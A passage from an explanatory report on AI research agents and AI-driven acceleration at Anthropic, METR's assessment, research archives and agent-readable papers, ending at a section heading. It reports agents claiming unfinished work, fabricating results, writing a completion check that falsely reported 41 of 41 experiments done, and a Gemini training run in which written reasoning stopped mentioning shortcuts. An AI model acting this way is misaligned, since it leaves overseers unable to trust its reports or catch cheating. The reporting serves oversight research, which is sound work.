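The agents made their mistakes when those hypotheses ran into problems. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small experiments, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. An AI reviewer within the system never accepted a draft, and it often identified the same flaws as the human authors. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting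 again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the AI reviewer rejected the papers too, and both ran over the page limit, a fault that does not depend on anyone's opinion of AI.

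The agents might have done better with different software around the model. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, includes the view that stricter guardrails could have prevented some of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues tested part of this objection by repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found better data, but it used up its model budget in just over two days, ran experiments too small to settle the question and made no new contribution. Stricter control could also make results worse. While developing their agents, Wen and colleagues found that a fixed sequence of steps worked worse than no prescribed sequence.

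### A larger test with newer models

Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with newer models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) have already run a similar but larger test, described in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to American national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. The scientists also set the criteria for success. Nine agents attempted all 15 projects, with no time limit.

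None of the 135 papers met every condition. The standard was severe, since missing one condition meant failing and some conditions concerned records such as a dated plan. Only seven papers had all the required files and records in order. The table shows how many of each model's 15 papers met at least 90% of the conditions in each category, and how many met every honesty condition.

| Model | Honest (every condition) | Honest (90%) | Complete (90%) | Met the scientist's standard (90%) |
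|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The newer models failed completely under strict marking, but they came much closer to passing than that result suggests. Missing records were one problem, and another was that 83 of the 135 papers missed scientific targets the scientists had set. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, so its lead may partly reflect bias toward its own work.

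The results on honesty matter most for oversight. In 90 papers, the text did not match the code, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had never completed. Opus 4.8 made such claims in 9 of its 15 papers and GPT-6 Astra in one. But Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented results in Opus 4.8's final papers. They had told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, which may explain some of the difference. The agent caught five false results before they reached a paper.

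Some false claims came from bad checks. Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that all its planned experiments had finished, but the program took its list from the script that launched the experiments, not from the original plan. It reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started. A supervisor who saw only this final check would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found agents accepting their own work too easily in 58 of them.

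### Trials with software developers

The tests so far do not measure uplift, which is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. Employees of AI companies have estimated their own uplift, but a randomised trial is a better guide because chance decides when a developer may use AI. METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that the AI models they used slowed them down. Those models are now far out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up suggesting that newer models speed developers up materially, but METR no longer considers the method reliable.

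Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to make the work faster and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose AI would halve the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and make no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds those five, the trial finds no benefit. METR therefore believes the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data show.

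Timing tasks has also become difficult because many developers now run several agents at once. Suppose three tasks would take an hour each by hand. With three agents working in parallel, each task takes two hours, but all three are done in two hours instead of three. By time per task, the developer is half as fast, even though they get more done in a day. METR is exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' records.

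### Why agents can succeed at one task and fail at another

A reliable score lets an agent make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas. If only 1% of its ideas work, it still has a 78% chance of finding at least one good idea in 150 attempts, and it can use the score to identify which one to keep. Without a score, it has to recognise the good idea itself. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, which may help explain why AI systems have proved major theorems but still write poor research papers.

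The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such signal. They could learn from reviews that a draft was bad, but not which of many possible changes would make it good. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents. They could not tell whether the reviewers had this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

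Agents can still do poorly when their results can be scored. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recently published one. The models had never seen the published method, which lets an AI system teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The test has covered only one invention so far, but it is a useful contrast with the 97% in the weak-to-strong study, since both tests had measurable results. Scores probably help most when small changes lead step by step to a good solution, and less when nothing improves until several new ideas are combined.

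How much these failures would slow AI research depends on how much of it needs that kind of invention. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. If so, agents could greatly speed up the field without being able to write a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues accept that faster AI progress may not require open-ended research, but they consider the question unsettled.

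Companies can also turn some open problems into scored ones by writing better tests. Wen and colleagues expect writing such tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. People would then spend less time proposing and running experiments and more time deciding what the agents should optimise. They would also have to anticipate how agents might cheat. Wen and colleagues designed their tests to resist cheating but still did not foresee some of it.

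## Evidence from inside AI companies

Controlled tests measure what AI systems can do on chosen tasks, but not how much faster a whole company works once its staff use them every day. The best evidence on that comes from the companies' own records. Anthropic has published figures on its code and staff output, and in the autumn of 2026 it let METR study much of its unpublished data.

### Code and code review at Anthropic

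In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been a few per cent before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Other software generates some of the remaining code, so people didn't write all of it.

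The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Most of the rise came after 2025. METR researcher Kwa (2026) notes that output per person was 2.5 times the 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times that level in the first quarter of 2026.

Claude has done some work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, it shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude also traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

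Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges success by looking for sessions in which the user did not have to correct anything, so the measured rate could also rise if engineers stopped reading the code closely and made fewer corrections.

Anthropic says that human code review is now a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code would need eight hours to read eight times as much at the same pace. The company therefore has Claude check proposed changes before they can be merged. In a test on old code, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer helps, but it would have missed the other two-thirds.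 A reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may also overlook the problems that the model overlooked while writing it.

Some employees describe losing track of their own work. One said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of one another, such as help getting a script to run, because each had created "a little mutual awareness". The favours were an informal way for people to learn what their colleagues were doing.

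### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic says that the eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and people are tempted to build things they don't need when code is easy to produce.

Kwa tried to work out how much more research the extra code represents. He began with a simple production function in which β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI:

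research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If researchers spent half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research (8^0.5).

This result hardly changes if code is a poor substitute for other work. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, researchers would gain little from extra code and would move their time to other tasks. For them to produce eight times as much code anyway, AI would have to make coding about 23 times faster. The time freed for other work would still raise their total output to about 2.8 times its previous level.

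Other assumptions lower the estimate. If AI speeds up routine code much more than difficult code, Kwa's figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, although with so few developers the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is equally wordy, researchers get only about twice as much done. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level.

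He is less sure how to discount code that is barely useful. His examples from METR include a tool for diagramming a project's tasks and dependencies, which staff would never have written by hand. His central estimate is that coding agents alone make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive. He presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with, and says that only Claude has checked his mathematics.

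Staff gave a higher figure in Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Developers have overestimated such gains before. AI slowed the developers in the early-2025 trial by 20%, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), but Kwa reports that they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

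People also confuse speed with value. In a survey published in May 2026 (METR, 2026), respondents reported a median gain of 3 times in their speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. An engineer may finish a chart in one hour instead of three, but the company gains little if nobody needed it.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests a stricter way to read the poll. On this reading, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would do equally well without any AI assistance if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point.

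### METR's assessment

More productive staff do not necessarily produce better models sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore examined whether the models themselves were improving faster than before and whether AI was the reason.

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

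This was much deeper access than METR had for its check of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. For that check, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores and questionnaire answers from Anthropic, one interview and ten working days of access to the model. In the longer assessment, METR saw test scores for models that Anthropic had never released. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to use those models itself.

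METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and changing them gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because earlier figures for Anthropic were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to standard tests than other companies' models. Low earlier figures would be a reason to doubt the 1.9, while a difference in tuning would be a reason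 to doubt the 1.4.

The public models alone could be explained by Anthropic making a single large jump with Mythos and otherwise improving at its usual pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the newer, unreleased models rule this out, and notes that they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A combination of a jump and faster progress remains possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well.

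Weighing all the evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they said they would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which standard tests measure best, and Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of those tests. Progress on choosing research questions could be much slower, and this index would not show it.

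### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a subjective judgement that it calls substantially uncertain. It is more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It also thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI has contributed. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

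A rival explanation is that Anthropic adopted a new training method later than its main competitor, OpenAI. The method produces reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering by practising on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up across the industry, seemingly because of these models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount about a year later, perhaps because Anthropic had been late to adopt the same method.

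Nothing METR was able to publish rules out a new training method as the cause of the speed-up. Such a method can speed up progress without faster growth in computing power, and METR itself doubts that AI caused most of the initial rise. A new method should produce a faster but roughly constant pace, which is how nostalgebraist describes OpenAI's experience. If AI is doing more of the research with each model, the pace should instead keep rising. About a year of scores is too little to distinguish the two explanations, especially when the speed-up could be a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

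METR has other reasons for crediting AI, but Anthropic redacted them. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says this removed most of the evidence it found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

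Salvaggio objects that Anthropic commissioned this evidence and then redacted it. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic did invite METR. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast. During the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

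One argument for METR's independence is that it kept control of its methods and conclusions, took no fee and had publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence earlier in the year. Its finding was also awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the conclusions harder to check, but said the redacted details could help other companies go faster.

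This is a good answer to the suspicion that Anthropic bought the result, but it does not show whether METR interpreted the data correctly. Honest evaluators can misread ambiguous evidence, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. A second group of evaluators with the same access could test METR's interpretation without exposing the details to competitors. Mowshowitz instead supports having the US Congress subpoena the evidence.

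### From doubled progress to tenfold research labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the speed of researchers' work, because that work is only one of the things that make models better. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of that speedup. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

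Cotra starts from effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that computing power and better algorithms each used to double effective compute once a year, for a total of two doublings. Twice that pace is four doublings a year. Computing power still supplies one, so algorithms must supply the other three by improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms had been responsible for two-thirds of past progress instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

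Better algorithms require both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that this computing power has not grown faster than usual. Under the production function she uses, the pace of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of research labour, so researchers have to get four times as much done to double the pace and nine times as much to triple it.

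The next table shows the results of applying these two steps to several of METR's figures, assuming that algorithms and computing power contributed equally in the past and that AI caused the whole speed-up.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Increase in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
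| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the increase in labour falls from 9 times to about 6.8.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more help to stay at the new pace. She thinks the increase might be about tenfold after several months of this, though she says it could be much more or much less. She compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. A team ten times as large would achieve less, because its members would have to coordinate and wait for one another.

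Cotra finds support in informal polls from October, in which Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Since staff also tend to overestimate such gains, the match with Cotra's figure may be a coincidence.

Cotra's result depends heavily on how her calculation combines its steps. Kwa thinks researchers would need to be only about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace. He gives labour slightly more weight than Cotra does, and his calculation has no separate step for training computing power and no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra's square-root rule also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power. If the elasticity were 0.5, extra labour could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress, less than the 2.5-fold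 increase her argument needs. In that case, either something besides AI labour sped Anthropic up or progress has not doubled.

Even the low rows of the table matter for oversight. A 1.3-fold speed-up in the models would be hard to notice from outside, but it could mean that researchers were doing more than twice as much work, and someone would have to check all of it.

### Anthropic's threshold and its risk reports

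Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a warning level for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, under the version that took effect in July 2026, this level is reached when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

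Cotra believes that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's estimate comes close to showing that, but it uses a different baseline, the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which METR notes may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace at some earlier time, twice METR's baseline would fall short of the threshold.

Over the year, Anthropic described itself as increasingly close to the threshold. In April, it described the acceleration as "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. In August, it said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In early November, it said in the document it filed to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

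METR had access to the private version of the August report, which was less definite. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but added that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

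METR had found more serious problems in the February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but said the report did not adequately support it. METR criticised the small sample and wording of a survey of Anthropic staff, which was an important piece of evidence, and found that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a whole field.

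The February report also relied heavily on evidence the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. Outside reviewers could catch a miscounted survey answer because Anthropic gave them unpublished material.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

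OpenAI describes its progress by the kind of work its systems can do. Its announcement of an "automated research intern" in September 2026 shows what OpenAI can delegate, but not how much faster its models are improving. A company with a capable automated intern could still spend most of its time waiting for computing power or for people to decide what to do next.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This is compatible with Anthropic's 80% figure,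 since Claude can write most of the lines in a change while a person directs the work.

In an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, instead called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was referring to AI that helps build its successors, which is much weaker than AI that builds them without people.

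Both of Google DeepMind's statements could be true. AI could be supplying most of the extra research effort that the lab needs just to keep its pace as ideas get harder to find. AI would then be a major factor in every new model, even though the index rose no faster than before. The lab may also have sped up between October and late November, though a few weeks is a short time for a change in trend to show.

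Google DeepMind and Anthropic may differ partly because they measure progress differently. METR's estimate for Anthropic was as low as 1.1 under some reasonable assumptions, and a company that measured a 1.1-fold increase in its own index could fairly report no significant speed-up. The starting date also matters, because a lab that had gained from reasoning models before its comparison began would show a steadier trend than one that adopted them partway through.

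Anthropic may also be further ahead in using AI for research. Its engineers could have better agents, or its projects could depend more on coding and less on scarce computing power. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is real, because the companies use different indexes and Google DeepMind produced its October figures itself. A fairer comparison would apply one index to both companies' models, including unreleased ones, and date each model from the day most staff could use it.

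## How AI research agents share findings in text, archives and machine-readable papers

People can follow automated research only if the agents leave records they can read. In many current systems, agents share findings through reports, code and messages in ordinary language, although researchers are also testing models that exchange internal numbers instead. Even when the records are readable, people may not have time to read them, and the agents may leave out what matters most.

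### A shared archive for research agents

An AI agent starts each session without what was learned in the last one, unless it was written down. Developers therefore give research agents a shared store for their results. *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that the team built for this at the chip company NVIDIA. The system uses Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. Each contribution is a saved version with links to the earlier work it builds on.

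Zhang and colleagues ran Agora on one problem for nearly 12 days. Thirteen agents had to set the internal numbers of a small language model. They drew on 141 existing models but could not train the new one on any text. Nobody assigned tasks, and no agent acted as manager. At the start of each session, an agent read an archive summary listing leading results, untested ideas and neglected directions. It then chose an earlier contribution, downloaded the code, made one change and ran the test. It published the new code and score with a description of what it had tried. Agents could also post hypotheses or try to reproduce one another's results.

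The agents published 1,703 contributions. They reduced the model's prediction error from 3.39 to 1.90 bits per byte, while a similar model trained in the usual way scores about 1.0. The winning method built on 144 earlier contributions, and all 13 agents contributed to it. The agents also recorded failures, which later agents cited when deciding what to try.

Sharing also led the agents to concentrate on one idea. The first 18 scored attempts produced about 98% of the improvement, and the next 1,106 produced the rest. After several days, more than a third of all activity belonged to a single group of similar contributions. Zhang and colleagues added a summary of neglected directions and told eight of the agents to consult it. About three hours later, one of those agents set a new best score by changing a part of the model that few others had explored.

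People can steer a search without reading every report, but they depend on how the software summarises the search. For example, Agora groups contributions whose descriptions are similar enough. At its default similarity threshold, the largest group would have held only about 8% of the activity, and people could easily have missed the crowding.

The agents posted 165 verifications of one another's work and reported no failures. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same code on the same hardware always gives the same score. Rerunning the code can expose a false score but not a wrong explanation. In one case, two scores differed by slightly more than the instructions allowed, but the checking agent attributed the difference to hardware and confirmed the result. Agents also proposed reasons why progress had stalled, but nobody tested them.

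Even this archive did not capture everything that influenced the agents. Eight of them ran on one machine and could see which programs the others were running, and some used this information to choose experiments. Zhang and colleagues kept no separate log of their own interventions, so they had to reconstruct them from other records.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes agents that submit papers to an archive, where a reviewer agent assesses them. The agents can also send each other private mail. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents form teams through a shared forum and keep lists of dead ends that every team can read.

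Agents sometimes need a reason to share their findings. *Athanor* (2026) describes a team whose members read one another's files 37 times in the first 16 hours but wrote no notes for their teammates. The operator then told them that the team's joint submission would count. From then on, ideas and partly trained models moved between agents within hours.

### How much one person could read

Agora's agents published about 170 contributions on most days, or about 1,190 a week at that rate. The next table shows how many of them a reviewer could read in 30 hours a week, using three assumed reading times.

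| Depth of reading | Time for each | Read in a week | Share of the agents' output | Reviewers needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim the description and score | 2 minutes | 900 | 76% | 1.3 |
| Read the description and the code change | 10 minutes | 180 | 15% | 6.6 |
| Rerun the code and examine the explanation | 1 hour | 30 | 2.5% | 40 |

Zhang and colleagues let 13 agents publish without human review during a 12-day run. If each item took an hour to check, 40 people would have to work full-time to keep up with the agents, and one person would need more than a year to check the whole run.

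A reviewer could instead start from the winning method and read only the 145 contributions in its history, which would take about 24 hours at ten minutes each. This is a sensible way to learn how the method works, but it gives a poor basis for judging how good the method is. The agents made 1,124 scored attempts against the same 200 texts, so part of the winning score may come from a lucky fit with those texts. A reviewer who read only the winning method's history would not see how many other attempts the agents had made.

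### What ordinary papers leave out

Scientific papers stay readable by leaving out most of the work behind them. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared 23 machine-learning papers with 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements. Missing hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training a model, accounted for about a quarter of the gaps.

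Authors also tend to leave out failed attempts and abandoned branches, since a paper usually presents a direct path to a result that worked. An agent that cannot see those failures may spend money repeating them. In 24,008 recorded agent runs on a set of AI research tasks, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent.

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the paper as the main record with an agent-native research artifact, a four-layer folder of linked files that agents can search, run and extend.

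| Layer | What it contains | What an agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific logic | The problem, the claims, what would disprove each claim and the experiments that test it | Find out what the researchers concluded and why |
| Code | The core code, the settings with reasons for them, and the required software and hardware | Rerun the method or adapt it |
| Exploration graph | A branching history of questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction | Avoid known failures and see why the researchers chose their approach |
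| Evidence | Exact results and logs | Compare a claim with the raw output |

An agent can follow links between the layers from a claim to the experiment that tested it, and from there to the code and results. An agent checking a claim can receive the code without the evidence layer, so it cannot copy the expected numbers.

An AI agent would fill in these files for researchers. At the end of each working session, it would go through the conversation between the researcher and their coding agent and record the decisions, experiments and dead ends. It would label each idea as the researcher's or the AI's, and AI suggestions would keep that label until the researcher confirmed them. Another program converts existing papers and code into artifacts, but it can't recover anything that nobody recorded.

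Under the plan, software would first check that a paper's files are complete and its links work. An AI auditor would then judge whether the evidence supports the claims, and another agent would rerun the main experiments on a small scale. Finally, human reviewers would judge whether the work is new and important, saving time by trusting the earlier checks.

### How well the artifacts work

Liu and colleagues gave some agents these artifacts and others the conventional record, usually a paper with its code. For a few tasks without a published paper, an AI model wrote one. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest models.

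| Test | Conventional record | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about results and methods in the paper | 80.8% | 95.6% |
| Questions about settings and other details | 67.8% | 92.6% |
| Questions about failed attempts | 15.7% | 81.4% |
| All 450 questions | 72.4% | 93.7% |
| Reproducing experiments, weighted by difficulty | 57.4% | 64.4% |

Much of the gain probably comes from extra information rather than the new format. The artifacts drew on the experts' lists of requirements or on records of failed runs, which agents without the artifacts did not have. In a fairer comparison, limited to the 230 questions that agents could answer from a published paper, the artifact raised accuracy from 89.8% to 96.7%, a useful but much smaller improvement.

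The reproduction test has the same weakness. Agents also fabricated results in two of the 15 runs with conventional records and one of the 15 with artifacts, so their reports still needed checking even with the better records.

Liu and colleagues also asked agents to improve on existing solutions to five research tasks. Agents given a record of past failures made a useful first move sooner on all five, but finished ahead on only three. On one of the other two, speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip, the agent with the record kept to a design favoured there. The agent without it overtook the first by compressing the input data, an idea that was not in the record. An older model did better with the record on both of the tasks where Sonnet 4.6 had done worse with it. Five tasks are too few to be sure, but a detailed history may help weaker agents while discouraging stronger ones from trying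 something new.

The AI auditor was good at finding errors but poor at grading. It found 95 of the 115 errors that Liu and colleagues planted in 23 artifacts, including every claim that cited a nonexistent experiment, but it caught only 5 of 23 experiments that supposedly tested a nonexistent claim. In 17 of the artifacts, it rounded the overall score up just enough to recommend acceptance. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI should list the problems and a fixed formula should decide the grade. Until then, the auditor's list of errors is more useful to a busy human reviewer than its grade.

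### A market for agents' findings

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a way for such artifacts to circulate between institutions. They expect AI to make ideas almost free while laboratory tests remain expensive, and they want markets to help decide which ideas to test.

Under one proposal, an agent would first register an idea, with proof of the date. AI critics would then stake computing credits or tokens on whether the idea was sound and practical. A laboratory could buy a licence to test it, and if the experiment succeeded, software would automatically pay the agent's side a share of the proceeds.

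Institutions could also sell negative results, but buyers cannot judge information before seeing it and have no reason to pay afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a registry of encoded descriptions of past experiments. An agent planning an experiment could check whether someone had already run it, then pay for the result. Sellers might run thousands of pointless experiments to collect fees, or register false failures to mislead rivals. The researchers therefore propose that sellers put down a deposit that they would lose if an audit found fraud.

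This is only a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that the long records agents keep "may ultimately be illegible to human domain experts". If scientists relied mainly on such records, human oversight could suffer, especially in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

Their remedy is to store the full record for agents and have AI generate papers from it when people need them. At important milestones, the system would save a fixed version so that people could discuss the same text. People would not have to read the full record, but an AI system would choose what to leave out, much as human authors do now. It might also make mistakes. In Lee and colleagues' test, the text of many AI-written papers did not match the code. A reader could catch such a mismatch only by checking the full record.

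The market could also leave people with less say over research questions if AI critics set the price of each idea and laboratories use those prices to decide what to study.

### When written reasoning stops mentioning shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or monitoring software can read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how training can make this reasoning less informative. Google examined a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

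The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. Someone who only counted the words would have wrongly concluded that cheating had fallen.

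In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is evidence that the penalty caused the change, though one comparison between small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Google did not use the run for any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

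An archive could have the same gap. If an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, software that builds an exploration graph from the agent's sessions would have to find the shortcut in the code or the results.

### When a team of agents leaves safety to someone else

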